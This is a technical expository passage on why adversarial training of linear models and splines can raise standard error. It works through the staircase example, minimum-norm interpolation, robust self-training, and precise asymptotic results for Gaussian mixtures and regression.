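$$y = m\lfloor x\rceil + \sigma v, \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),$$

where $\lfloor x\rceil$ is $x$ rounded to the nearest whole number. With slope $m = 1$, the true function is a staircase that is flat around each whole number and rises by 1 between neighbours. The attacker can move an input only among the three points that round to the same whole number. Those points share one label distribution, so the perturbations are consistent.

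The staircase matches the line $y = x$ at the whole numbers, so the line predicts almost every input correctly and is off by only $\varepsilon$ at the rare inputs in between. But the line is not robust, because its prediction changes when the attacker moves the input. A robust function needs a flat step at every whole number.

The models are cubic splines, smooth curves made of cubic pieces. The pieces can join at every possible input, so the family includes a curve that matches the staircase at all of them. Standard training minimises

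$$\sum_{i=1}^n \left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\int f''(t)^2\,dt,$$

and adversarial training replaces each squared error with the largest one among the three allowed points. Both problems are convex, so a solver finds the global minimum. Raghunathan and colleagues also tuned $\lambda$ separately for each method and sample size, using the test error itself, which rules out a badly chosen penalty as the cause. Only the limited sample remains.

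With 40 training samples and $m = 1$, the adversarially trained spline had the higher standard error. The first five stairs hold most of the probability, so a small sample often misses some of the others. If there are ten stairs, the paper's weights give the last one a probability of just under 1%, and a sample of 40 misses it 68% of the time. The standard spline is close to a straight line, and extending that line gives the right values at the missing stairs. The adversarially trained spline has to be flat at the last stair in the sample. Because the penalty applies to curvature and not to slope, it is smallest when the spline stays flat beyond that stair.

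Consider a simplified case with ten stairs, noiseless labels and training points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the function must be exactly flat on a short interval at each training point. The function predicts 4 everywhere beyond 4, so its squared errors on the five missing stairs are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. These stairs have a combined probability of 4.8% and add about 0.52 to the mean squared error. The straight line makes no error on any stair, and its errors on the perturbed inputs add at most $\delta/4$, or 0.0025 if those inputs make up 1% of the data.

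With 25,000 samples, the training set contained every stair, and the adversarially trained spline was close to the true function. Its standard error was slightly lower than the standard spline's because it had the right values even at perturbed inputs too rare to appear in the sample.

If the slope is $m = 0$, the true function is zero everywhere, and flat extrapolation is correct. In the simulations with this slope, adversarial training gave a lower standard error at every sample size. Suppose noise produces the labels 0.3 at $x = 0$ and $-0.2$ at $x = 1$. A straight line through these points reaches $-4.2$ at $x = 9$, while a curve that stays flat after $x = 1$ is still at $-0.2$. Adversarial training helps here only because the labels are noisy. Without noise, both methods find the zero function from a single sample. The increase in standard error at $m = 1$ appears with or without noise.

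Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar drop in standard accuracy at small sample sizes when they added randomly chosen perturbations to the training set instead of worst-case ones. In this problem, then, the drop comes from having to fit perturbed points, even if they aren't worst-case, and ordinary data augmentation can produce it too.

In their 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues add one point at a time to a noiseless version of the problem, with ten stairs and training points at 0 to 4. Adding another whole number changes nothing, because the line already predicts its label. Adding a perturbed input (2.5, 3.5 or 4.5) with its correct label raises the error sharply, because it changes the direction in which the curve extrapolates. The error rises most when the added point is near the edge of the training data.

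They also prove that the gap can grow without limit. In their construction, the number of samples is proportional to the number of stairs $s$, and training includes the whole flat interval at each sampled stair. As $s$ increases, the standard spline's error goes to zero, while the ratio of the augmented spline's error to the standard spline's error grows at least as fast as $s^2$. More data removes the extra error for a fixed staircase, but not if the staircase gets longer at the same rate. For classifiers, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that the best robust boundary stays close to the Bayes boundary when the classifier can take any shape, but their finite-sample guarantee needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the input dimension.

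### A three-dimensional example

The 2020 paper reduces the problem to linear regression without noise, which can be solved by hand. The label is $y = x^\top\theta^*$ for a true parameter vector $\theta^*$. There are fewer training points than parameters, so many vectors fit the data exactly. *Minimum-norm interpolation* selects the one with the smallest Euclidean length. The *standard estimator* fits the original training points this way, and the *augmented estimator* fits the original and added points together.

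If $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction, the standard error of an estimate $\theta$ is

$$L(\theta) = (\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

An error in a parameter therefore counts for more if the inputs vary a lot along its direction.

Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ be the coordinate directions in three dimensions, and let $\theta^* = (1, 0, 0)$. The inputs have variance 1 along $e_1$ and 10 along $e_2$. The only training point is $e_3$, with label 0.

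1. The training point fixes the third parameter at 0 and leaves the other two open. The shortest solution sets them to 0 as well, so the standard estimator is $(0, 0, 0)$. Its only mistake is an error of 1 in the first parameter, and its standard error is $1 \times 1^2 = 1$.
2. Now add the point $e_1 + e_2$ with its correct label, which is 1. The first two parameters must add up to 1. The shortest solution divides this sum equally, so the augmented estimator is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$.
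3. Both of these parameters are now wrong by 0.5. The standard error is $1 \times 0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.75$.

Adding one correct, noiseless data point has raised the standard error from 1 to 2.75. The new label determines the sum of two parameters but not their individual values, and the minimum-norm rule assigns half of that sum to a direction where an error of the same size adds ten times as much to the standard error.

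With $\theta^* = (1, 0, 0)$, the points $e_3$ and $e_1 + e_2$ have different labels, so $e_1 + e_2$ is not a consistent perturbation of $e_3$. Changing the true vector to $(1, 0, 1)$ gives both points the label 1 and makes the perturbation consistent. The errors of the two estimators stay the same because both estimate the third parameter exactly. The standard estimator predicts 0 at $e_1 + e_2$, so an attacker can now fool it by perturbing $e_3$ to that point. Adding the point to the training data corrects this prediction but raises the standard error.

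For general parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the standard estimator has error $\lambda_1\theta_1^2 + \lambda_2\theta_2^2$. The augmented estimator sets both parameters to $(\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$, so each is off by $(\theta_1-\theta_2)/2$ in size. Subtracting one error from the other gives

$$(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\left(\frac{\theta_1-\theta_2}{2}\right)^2 - \lambda_1\theta_1^2 - \lambda_2\theta_2^2 = \frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{4}\Big[\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2) - \lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2)\Big].$$

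If $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ is positive, the added point raises the standard error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

With $\theta_2 = 0$, this simplifies to $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$, which holds in the example. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are both positive and neither is more than three times the other, no choice of variances makes the added point harmful. If $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ is negative, the general inequality reverses.

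### The general result

Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper covers any number of dimensions, training points and added points. It splits what the standard estimator gets wrong into two perpendicular vectors. The vector $v$ is the part of $\theta^*$ that the added points reveal, and $w$ is the part that remains unknown even with them. The standard estimator is missing $v + w$, and the augmented estimator is missing only $w$, so

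$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) - L(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}) = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The term $v^\top\Sigma v$ measures the gain from learning $v$ and is never negative. The term $2w^\top\Sigma v$ can have either sign, and it is negative when errors along $v$ and $w$ partly cancel in the predictions. Learning $v$ then removes an error that was offsetting part of the error along $w$.

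In the example, $v = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $w = (0.5, -0.5, 0)$. The gain is 2.75 and the cross term is $-4.5$, for a net change of $-1.75$. Before augmentation, the mistakes along $e_2$, a direction in which mistakes add heavily to the error, were $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, so they cancelled.

Because $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular, adding correct data never moves the estimate further from $\theta^*$ in ordinary distance. In the example, the distance falls from 1 to 0.71. The standard error can still rise because it weights directions by $\Sigma$, while the minimum-norm rule weights them equally. Raghunathan and colleagues describe this as a wrong *inductive bias*: the rule for choosing among functions that fit the data does not suit the distribution of the inputs.

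Corollary 1 lists three conditions, each of which guarantees that adding data does not raise the standard error:

- $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so errors in all directions cost the same. In the example, setting both variances to 1 makes the error fall from 1 to 0.5.
- The training and added points together span the whole input space. They then determine every parameter, and the error is zero.
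- There is only one added point, and it is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, which means that it lies along a principal axis of the inputs. Adding $e_1$ alone reveals the first parameter and brings the error to zero.

The eigenvector condition needs a correction, because the proof in the paper's appendix applies it to the part of the added point that is perpendicular to the training inputs. The result can fail if only the point itself is an eigenvector. For example, let $\theta^* = (3, -1, 1)$ with variances 1, 1 and 10, and take $(1, 1, 1)$ as the training point. Its label is 3, so the standard estimator is $(1, 1, 1)$, with an error of 8. Adding the eigenvector $(1, 0, 0)$, whose label is also 3, changes the estimate to $(3, 0, 0)$ and raises the error to 11.

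The appendix also shows that no single added point raises the error if the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is at most twice the smallest and the part of $\theta^*$ that the training data leaves unknown is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. In the three-dimensional example, the unknown part lies along $e_1$, but the ratio of the two relevant variances is 10. Points in the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$ do not raise the error if they are within about 19.5 degrees of the $e_1$ axis. Points beyond that angle do, except those exactly along $e_2$, which have no effect.

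Proposition 1 relates the size of the increase to the complexity of the true function. If augmentation raises the standard error by more than $c$, then

$$\lVert\theta^*\rVert_2^2 - \lVert\hat\theta_{\text{std}}\rVert_2^2 > \gamma c,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive number that depends on the training points, the added points and $\Sigma$. A large increase therefore requires a true function that is considerably more complex, as measured by its norm, than the function that standard training finds. In the three-dimensional example, the increase can be at most about 2.5 times the squared length of $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$.

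The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Doubling $\theta^*$ quadruples any increase or decrease without changing its sign. Complexity limits the size of the harm, and the directions of $v$ and $w$ relative to $\Sigma$ determine whether any harm occurs.

### Local and global parts of a spline

A spline is linear in its coefficients, so the staircase problem is also a linear regression, with many features computed from the single input. Its penalty measures curvature rather than Euclidean length, but a change of coordinates converts curvature into Euclidean length, so Theorem 1 applies.

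In these coordinates, the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are waves across the range of inputs. Slow waves change the curve's overall shape and have large eigenvalues, so mistakes in them add a lot to the test error. Mistakes in fast waves add less, because these waves have small eigenvalues and change the curve only from one input to the next. In the three-dimensional example, $e_2$ is analogous to a slow, global wave and $e_1$ to a fast, local one.

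Two training points at whole numbers are enough for the standard spline to find the line. It still misses the flat steps, which are mostly local. A perturbed point next to a training point has both a local and a global component, just as $e_1 + e_2$ combines a direction where errors matter little with one where they matter a lot. The smoothest curve that fits such a point changes in both components, so learning a step also bends the overall shape. A point much further from the training data is almost entirely global and nearly perpendicular to the missing part, so adding it changes the curve little.

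### The same effect with a different norm

The cost is not peculiar to Euclidean length. An appendix to the 2020 paper replaces it with the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights, which favours solutions with many zeros. There are three possible inputs,

$$x_1 = (1.5, 1, 0), \qquad x_2 = (0, 1, 1.5), \qquad x_3 = (1.5, 0, 1),$$

where 1.5 is one permitted value of an adjustable entry. The true parameters are $(1, 1, 1)$, so every input has the label 2.5. The attacker can exchange $x_1$ and $x_2$.

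If the training set contains only copies of $x_1$, the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is $(1.67, 0, 0)$, which also predicts $x_3$ correctly but gives 0 for $x_2$. Adding $x_2$ through augmentation changes the solution to $(0, 2.5, 0)$, which is correct for $x_1$ and $x_2$ but gives 0 for $x_3$. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have probabilities of 90%, 1% and 9%, the standard error rises from 0.0625 to 0.5625, because $x_3$ is nine times as common as $x_2$. Minimizing the $\ell_1$ norm is a poor match for this problem because it favors solutions with zeros, and the true parameters have none.

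### Robust self-training

If the harm comes from treating all directions alike, information about $\Sigma$ should reduce it. Estimating $\Sigma$ takes inputs but no labels. *Robust self-training*, a method that earlier researchers had proposed for improving robust accuracy, uses unlabelled inputs in two steps:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled data.
2. Use its predictions to label the additional inputs, then train a new model adversarially on all the data, including perturbed versions of both the labelled and the unlabelled inputs.

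For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues analyse a version with unlimited unlabelled data. The new model has to fit the labelled points exactly and give the same prediction for every input and its allowed perturbations. Among the parameter vectors that do so, the method selects the one whose predictions are closest to those of the standard model:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{rst}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[(x^\top\theta - x^\top\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^2\right] = \arg\min_\theta\; (\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}}).$$

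The distance between the two models now uses the same weights as the standard error. In the three-dimensional example with $\theta^* = (1, 0, 1)$, the constraints again require the first two parameters to sum to 1. Minimum-norm interpolation minimises $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$, but robust self-training minimises $\theta_1^2 + 10\,\theta_2^2$, so it puts most of the sum on the first parameter.

| Estimator | Parameters | Distance from $\theta^*$ | Standard error |
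|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $(0, 0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Augmented, minimum norm | $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$ | 0.71 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | $(10/11, 1/11, 1)$ | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Theorem 2 guarantees that, in this setting, the standard error of robust self-training is never higher than that of the standard model, and that its robust error equals its standard error. The guarantee about standard error follows from Pythagoras' theorem, with distances measured by $\Sigma$. The constraints define a flat set that contains $\theta^*$, and $\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}$ is the nearest point of that set to $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$. Therefore

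$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) = (\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) + L(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}).$$

In the example, this becomes $1 = 10/11 + 1/11$. The robust error equals the standard error because no allowed perturbation changes the model's prediction or the true label.

The standard model's labels need not be correct. The theorem holds for any starting model that fits the labelled data, although a poor one gives a weaker guarantee. The theorem does require consistent perturbations. If they are inconsistent, $\theta^*$ may lie outside the constraint set, and moving to the nearest point in that set can increase the error.

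In the staircase problem, the standard spline predicts the right heights for stairs missing from the labelled sample. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs, robust self-training can place flat steps at those heights instead of extending the last labelled step. Raghunathan and colleagues found that this removed most of the extra error from adversarial training, and that robust self-training also removed part of it on CIFAR-10. Theorem 2 does not cover finite unlabelled data or neural networks, and the 2020 paper does not establish whether enough unlabelled data would eliminate the extra error for neural networks.

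### From added points to repeated attacks

Theorem 1 concerns minimum-norm interpolation of a fixed set of added points. It assumes a linear model, noiseless labels and more parameters than data. Adversarial training of a neural network uses new perturbations at every step, and these depend on the network's current weights. Nobody knows of a simple norm that such training minimises. The theorem therefore shows how adding correctly labelled perturbed data can do harm, but it applies to adversarially trained networks only by analogy.

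The analogy is exact when the labels are noiseless and each input has a finite set of consistent perturbations. The worst-case loss is then zero only if the model fits every perturbed copy, so adversarial training with a vanishing norm penalty gives the same solution as adding all the copies to the training set at once.

The usual attack budgets do not fit this description in a linear model. An $\ell_2$ ball around an input always includes points with different true values of $x^\top\theta^*$, unless $\theta^*$ is zero. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, study this kind of attack directly. For a budget $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss at a training point is

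$$\left(|y - x^\top\theta| + \varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2\right)^2.$$

They prove that, with more parameters than data, the minimum-norm interpolator of the original points minimises this loss for every budget up to a threshold. Below the threshold, $\ell_2$ adversarial training therefore gives the same model as standard training and doesn't lower standard accuracy. For the single training point $e_3$ with label 1, the threshold is 1. Any smaller budget gives the weights $(0, 0, 1)$, as standard training does, and any larger one sets all the weights to zero. The perturbation from $e_3$ to $e_1 + e_2$ has length 1.73, so an $\ell_2$ budget large enough to allow it would set the weights to zero instead of shifting them to $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$.

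With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the equivalent result gives the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. This interpolator generally differs from the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, so standard accuracy can rise or fall even at a small budget.

Later work on data augmentation also suggests that having more parameters than data matters. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) analyse linear regression in which a group of transformations, such as permutations of the inputs, leaves the true function unchanged. Training on all transformed copies always reduces the expected error when there are more samples than parameters and no penalty on the weights. It can increase the error when there are more parameters than samples, even if the original and transformed inputs are equally common.

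The noiseless analysis also leaves out a benefit of adversarial training. Its only source of error is what the data leaves undetermined, so it cannot capture any reduction in the effect of label noise. That reduction made adversarial training helpful in the staircase problem with slope 0. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) examines a regression whose features do not match the true function. Augmentation mainly reduced the variance, the part of the error that depends on which sample is drawn. The bias, the systematic part, rose markedly only when the augmentation was unrealistically strong. The paper's explanation is that the mismatched features already cause so much bias that augmentation adds little to it. The increase in Theorem 1 is entirely bias, so when the features are mismatched in this way, the reduction in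 variance could easily outweigh it.

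## How sample size and attack strength decide whether accuracy falls or rises

For several linear models, researchers have derived formulas for the standard error after adversarial training in terms of the attack budget and the number of training samples per input dimension, $n/d$. The formulas are exact in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio. In some of these models, adversarial training raises standard accuracy, but changing the sample size, budget or norm can cause it to reduce accuracy instead.

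### Separable and non-separable training sets

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, analyse the Gaussian mixture $x = y\mu + z$, mostly with equal noise in every direction. They train a linear classifier on a decreasing convex loss $\ell$, such as the logistic loss. The worst perturbation lowers every margin by the same amount, so adversarial training minimises

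$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\left(y_i\,w^\top x_i - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\right).$$

As before, the norm is $\lVert w\rVert_2$ under an $\ell_2$ budget and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Under an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the norm is the largest absolute weight.

A training set is *robustly separable* if some $w$ makes every one of these attacked margins positive. Doubling $w$ then doubles all the margins, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow. Many directions reach zero loss in this way, and they can have very different standard accuracies. The training loss therefore does not determine the accuracy. What matters is which direction the algorithm selects, and gradient descent converges to the *max-margin solution*, the unit vector $u$ that maximises

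$$\min_i\, y_i\,u^\top x_i - \varepsilon\lVert u\rVert_*.$$

If the training set is not robustly separable, the loss has a minimum at finite weights, and gradient descent finds it.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi derive a sharp threshold for $n/d$. When the dimension is large, the training set is almost certainly separable below the threshold and almost certainly not separable above it. The threshold falls as the attack budget grows. If $\mu$ has length 1 and the noise has variance 1, their formula gives a threshold of 3.7 samples per dimension without an attack, 1.5 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and 0.72 at a budget of 1. The same training set can therefore be separable for standard training but not for adversarial training.

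### No loss under an $\ell_2$ budget

An $\ell_2$ attack lowers the margin of every unit vector $u$ by exactly $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't change which vector has the largest margin. On robustly separable data, adversarial training therefore gives the same classifier as standard training, with the same standard accuracy. Similarly, in regression, small $\ell_2$ attacks leave the minimum-norm interpolator unchanged.

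On non-separable data, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that standard accuracy rises with the budget at every sample ratio they try. Where the gradient of the logistic loss is zero, $w$ points along a weighted average of the vectors $y_i x_i$, with the most weight on the points with the smallest margins. A larger budget shrinks $w$, which brings all the margins closer to zero and so makes the weights more equal. When the noise is equal in every direction, the plain average of the $y_i x_i$ contains all the sample's information about $\mu$, so accuracy rises as the direction of $w$ moves towards it.

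For $\mu$ of length 1 and unit noise, where the Bayes classifier has 84.1% accuracy, the formulas give:

| Samples per dimension | Separable up to an $\ell_2$ budget of | Standard accuracy up to that budget | Limit as the budget grows further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 70.2% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 71.8% | 79.3% |

Adversarial training reaches its highest standard accuracies, shown in the last column, just before the budget becomes so large that all the weights are zero. At that point the budget is greater than 1, the length of $\mu$, so the attacker can erase the whole signal and robust classification is hopeless.

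These gains depend on the noise being equal in every direction. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also study unequal noise, but only when $\mu$ lies along one principal axis of the noise, which excludes the tilt that lowers accuracy in the population limit.

### Losses and gains under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ budgets

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, adversarial training penalises the sum of the absolute weights. This sum differs between unit vectors, so the max-margin direction changes. Suppose there is a single training sample, with $yx = (0.9, 0.3)$. Standard training and $\ell_2$ adversarial training both give weights in this direction. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the best direction is that of the soft-thresholded vector $(0.6, 0)$, which gives the second coordinate zero weight. If the true mean is $\mu = (0.7, 0.7)$, standard accuracy falls from 81.2% to 75.8%.

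Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also find that standard accuracy falls on separable data as the $\ell_\infty$ budget grows. On non-separable data, it first rises and then falls, with a turning point that depends on $n/d$. If a training set becomes non-separable as the budget grows, accuracy can fall, rise and then fall again. Their simulations of gradient descent in 400 dimensions, averaged over 100 runs, agree closely with the formulas.

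On non-separable data, accuracy probably rises for the same reason as under an $\ell_2$ budget, which is that smaller weights make the training points count more equally. Accuracy later falls because training sets more of the weights to zero. Just before all the weights reach zero, only the coordinate with the largest average of $y_i x_i$ remains. In the 400-dimensional simulations, the entries of $\mu$ have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the largest is about 0.15, and that coordinate alone gives about 56% accuracy. In the population limit, accuracy does not rise, because standard training already gives the Bayes classifier.

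The accuracy losses on separable data also depend on $\mu$, whose signal these simulations spread over all the coordinates. In the one-sample example, if the true mean is changed to $(1, 0)$, the deletion raises accuracy from 82.9% to 84.1%. Separable data and an $\ell_\infty$ attack therefore do not guarantee a loss of accuracy.

When the attack is limited in $\ell_1$ norm, the accuracy curves have the same general shape. They fall on separable data, and rise and then fall on non-separable data. The mechanism is different, because a penalty on the largest weight makes the weights more equal in size instead of setting the small ones to zero. The entries of $\mu$ in the simulations vary widely, so equal weights do not suit them either.

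### Linear regression

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes every prediction in regression but none in classification. An $\ell_2$ attack can therefore raise the standard error in regression even with equal noise and unlimited data.

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, study labels $y = x^\top\theta_0 + \text{noise}$ with standard Gaussian inputs and $p$ coefficients. Their Proposition 3.2 shows that the best possible compromise between standard and robust error always has the form

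$$\theta = \frac{\theta_0}{1+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \geq 0,$$

so it shrinks all the true coefficients by the same factor. Shorter coefficients limit how far an attacker can move the prediction. If the signal and the noise both have variance 1 and the budget is 0.5, minimising the robust error alone gives $\gamma = 0.93$, which leaves the coefficients at 52% of their true values. The robust mean squared error falls from 2.05 to 1.76, and the standard one rises from 1 to 1.23.

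With limited data, shrinkage also has a benefit, because it reduces the errors that label noise causes in the estimated coefficients. Javanmard and colleagues find that adversarial training lowers the standard error when there are fewer samples than coefficients and raises it when samples far outnumber coefficients. As the attack budget grows, the standard error first falls and then rises.

As a rough calculation, suppose every coefficient of the ordinary least-squares estimate is multiplied by 0.52, with signal and noise variance still equal to 1. With twice as many samples as coefficients, the error in excess of the label noise falls from 1 to 0.50. With eleven times as many, it rises from 0.10 to 0.26. Adversarial training does not shrink a finite-sample estimate this uniformly, but it also reduces variance while adding bias.

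Tsipras and colleagues reported this pattern for images under $\ell_2$ attacks, but the Gaussian mixture does not reproduce it. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, adversarial training on the mixture gives no gain in standard accuracy with small separable samples and no loss with larger ones. For regression under other norms, Dohmatob and Scetbon's *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression* (2024) identifies some regimes where robustness requires no loss of standard accuracy and others where a loss may be unavoidable.

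The results above describe the end of training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) calculates the path stochastic gradient descent takes when each step uses a new sample. For least squares with Gaussian inputs from a single class, the adversarial risk evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in standard training where the learning rate and a penalty on the squared length of the weights both change over time.

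The averaged gradient shows where both changes come from. Let $s$ be the root mean squared prediction error, $\rho = \lVert w\rVert_2/s$ and $a = \varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Half the robust squared error then has the gradient

$$(1 + a\rho)\,\nabla\left(\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\right) + \left(\varepsilon^2 + \frac{a}{\rho}\right)w.$$

The first factor multiplies the learning rate, and the second shrinks the weights towards zero. The strength of the shrinkage relative to the first factor is $(\varepsilon^2 + a/\rho)/(1 + a\rho)$. With a budget of 0.5, this ratio is 4.1 when the weights are short and $\rho = 0.1$. It falls to 0.93 at the minimum in the example above, which is the value of $\gamma$ found there. Shrinkage is therefore strongest early in training, while the weights are short and the errors are large.

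If the process converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression, which is least squares with a fixed penalty on the squared length of the weights. Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the adversarial minimum, whereas noiseless standard least squares has such a rate. The analysis concerns adversarial risk, so it doesn't directly measure the loss of standard accuracy. But it suggests that the learning rate and stopping time can affect how much the weights shrink, and therefore standard accuracy.

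### When more data makes the model worse

More data brings the trained model closer to the solution of the robust problem. If that solution has a high standard error, extra data can raise the error on ordinary inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi, in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, examine this effect in a Gaussian mixture under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. They use the linear loss $-y\,w^\top x$ and restrict every weight to between $-W$ and $W$. Their Theorem 1 describes the expected value of this loss on ordinary inputs, which is not the same as the error rate, in three regimes:

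- Against a weak adversary, whose budget is well below the signal $\mu_j$ in every coordinate, each additional sample lowers the test loss.
- Against a medium adversary, with a budget just below the signals, the test loss falls, rises and falls again as samples accumulate. This is a *double-descent* curve.
- Against a strong adversary, whose budget is at least as large as every signal, the test loss eventually rises with each additional sample.

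Min and colleagues explain the regimes by two opposing effects of adding data. More data makes the training loss a better estimate of the population loss, but it also gives the adversary more points to corrupt. Solving the training problem explains the regimes more exactly. Let $\bar u_j$ be the average of $y_i x_{ij}$ over the sample. Training maximises $w_j\bar u_j - \varepsilon|w_j|$ for each coordinate, so it sets the weight to $W$ if $\bar u_j > \varepsilon$, to $-W$ if $\bar u_j < -\varepsilon$, and to zero otherwise.

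If the signal is smaller than the budget, only sampling noise can lift $\bar u_j$ above $\varepsilon$. Suppose the signal is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the budget is 1.5. The coordinate then gets its correct positive weight 40% of the time with one sample, 16% with 16 samples and 2% with 64. More data therefore makes the model more likely to ignore this useful coordinate.

The same calculation contradicts the theorem's medium regime, so this part of the theorem appears to be wrong. When the budget is below the signal, extra samples always make the correct weight more likely and the opposite weight less likely, so the test loss can only fall. Assigning $-W$ when $\bar u_j$ lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$, and $W$ when it lies between $-\varepsilon$ and 0, does produce a double-descent curve, but those weights do not minimise the stated loss.

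Min and colleagues' simulations with the actual error rate are better evidence for the medium regime. They use a threshold classifier on a one-dimensional mixture with centres at $\pm 1$ and unit noise. With attack budgets up to 0.5, the standard error falls after the first three samples. With budgets between 0.7 and 1, it rises for a while before falling, and with budgets above 1 it keeps rising.

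In this problem the attack moves the class centres to $\pm(1-\varepsilon)$. At a budget of 0.9 they are at $\pm 0.1$, so the attacked classes overlap almost completely and the training error hardly depends on the threshold. The standard error probably rises temporarily because a small sample keeps the threshold near the centre, and adding samples widens the range in which chance can place it. With enough data, the slight advantage of a threshold at zero becomes detectable. If the budget exceeds 1, the attacked classes swap sides, and the best threshold lies beyond all the attacked points and puts them in one class. As the sample grows, the outermost points lie further out, so the threshold moves out too and the standard error approaches 50%.

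An adversary's strength depends on the scale of the data. In simulations of single-input regression with standard Gaussian inputs, extra samples began to raise the standard error at a budget between 0.6 and 0.8. When the inputs were drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 5 and then increased by 1, this threshold was between 4 and 7. Min and colleagues suggest that the gaps between whole-number inputs protect the model. A simpler explanation is that the typical Poisson input is about six times as large as the typical Gaussian one.

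### A boundary made of steps

The clearest case of harmful data is a two-dimensional problem that Min and colleagues call the Manhattan model. It has $N$ columns, one at each whole number from 1 to $N$. Each column contains a positive point at height $\mu$ and a negative point at height $-\mu$, with $\mu$ below 1/4, and all $2N$ points are equally likely. The classifier is a piecewise-constant boundary $f$ that labels points above it positive. Among the boundaries with the lowest training error, training selects the one closest to zero overall.

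Standard training always produces $f = 0$, which makes no errors. Suppose the training set contains the positive point of one column. In adversarial training, the attacker can push that point down to height $\mu - \varepsilon$, so the boundary around the column has to drop to that height.

If $\varepsilon < 2\mu$, the lowered boundary is still above the negative point at $-\mu$, and the standard error stays at zero for every sample size. If $\varepsilon$ is between $2\mu$ and 1/2, the boundary drops below the negative point, and the classifier labels both points positive. Likewise, if the sample contains only the negative point, the classifier labels both points negative. If the sample contains both points of a column, no boundary can protect both from attack, so training protects only one.

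Every column in the sample therefore has one misclassified point, while every column missing from the sample has none. The expected standard error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

With ten columns, the standard error is 5% after one sample, 33% after ten and nearly 50% after fifty. This agrees with Theorem 4 of the paper, under which the standard error increases with every additional sample. The perturbations here are inconsistent because the attack can move a point past the opposite class. In the staircase problem they are consistent, and more data eventually removes the loss of standard accuracy.

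### Attacks along the signal direction

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, use consistent perturbations and still find that adversarial training lowers accuracy when the sample is small. The first coordinate of their inputs is $yr/2$, which gives the label without noise. The other $d-1$ coordinates are Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, and by less than $r/2$, so its sign never changes. The classifier that uses only this coordinate has zero standard and robust error.

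Their theorem covers samples with $n < d-1$, which are separable even by the noise alone. Gradient descent therefore ends at the max-margin solution. Let $a$ be the weight on the signal and $b$ the length of the weights on the noise coordinates, with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, and let $\gamma$ now stand for the largest margin that the noise coordinates can achieve on the training set. Adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ maximises

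$$a\left(\frac{r}{2}-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}\right) + b\gamma, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{a}{b} = \frac{r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}}{\gamma}.$$

The attack makes the signal, but not the noise, less useful for separating the training points, so a larger budget moves weight from the signal to the noise. An unrestricted $\ell_2$ attack does not have this effect because it reduces the margin equally in every direction.

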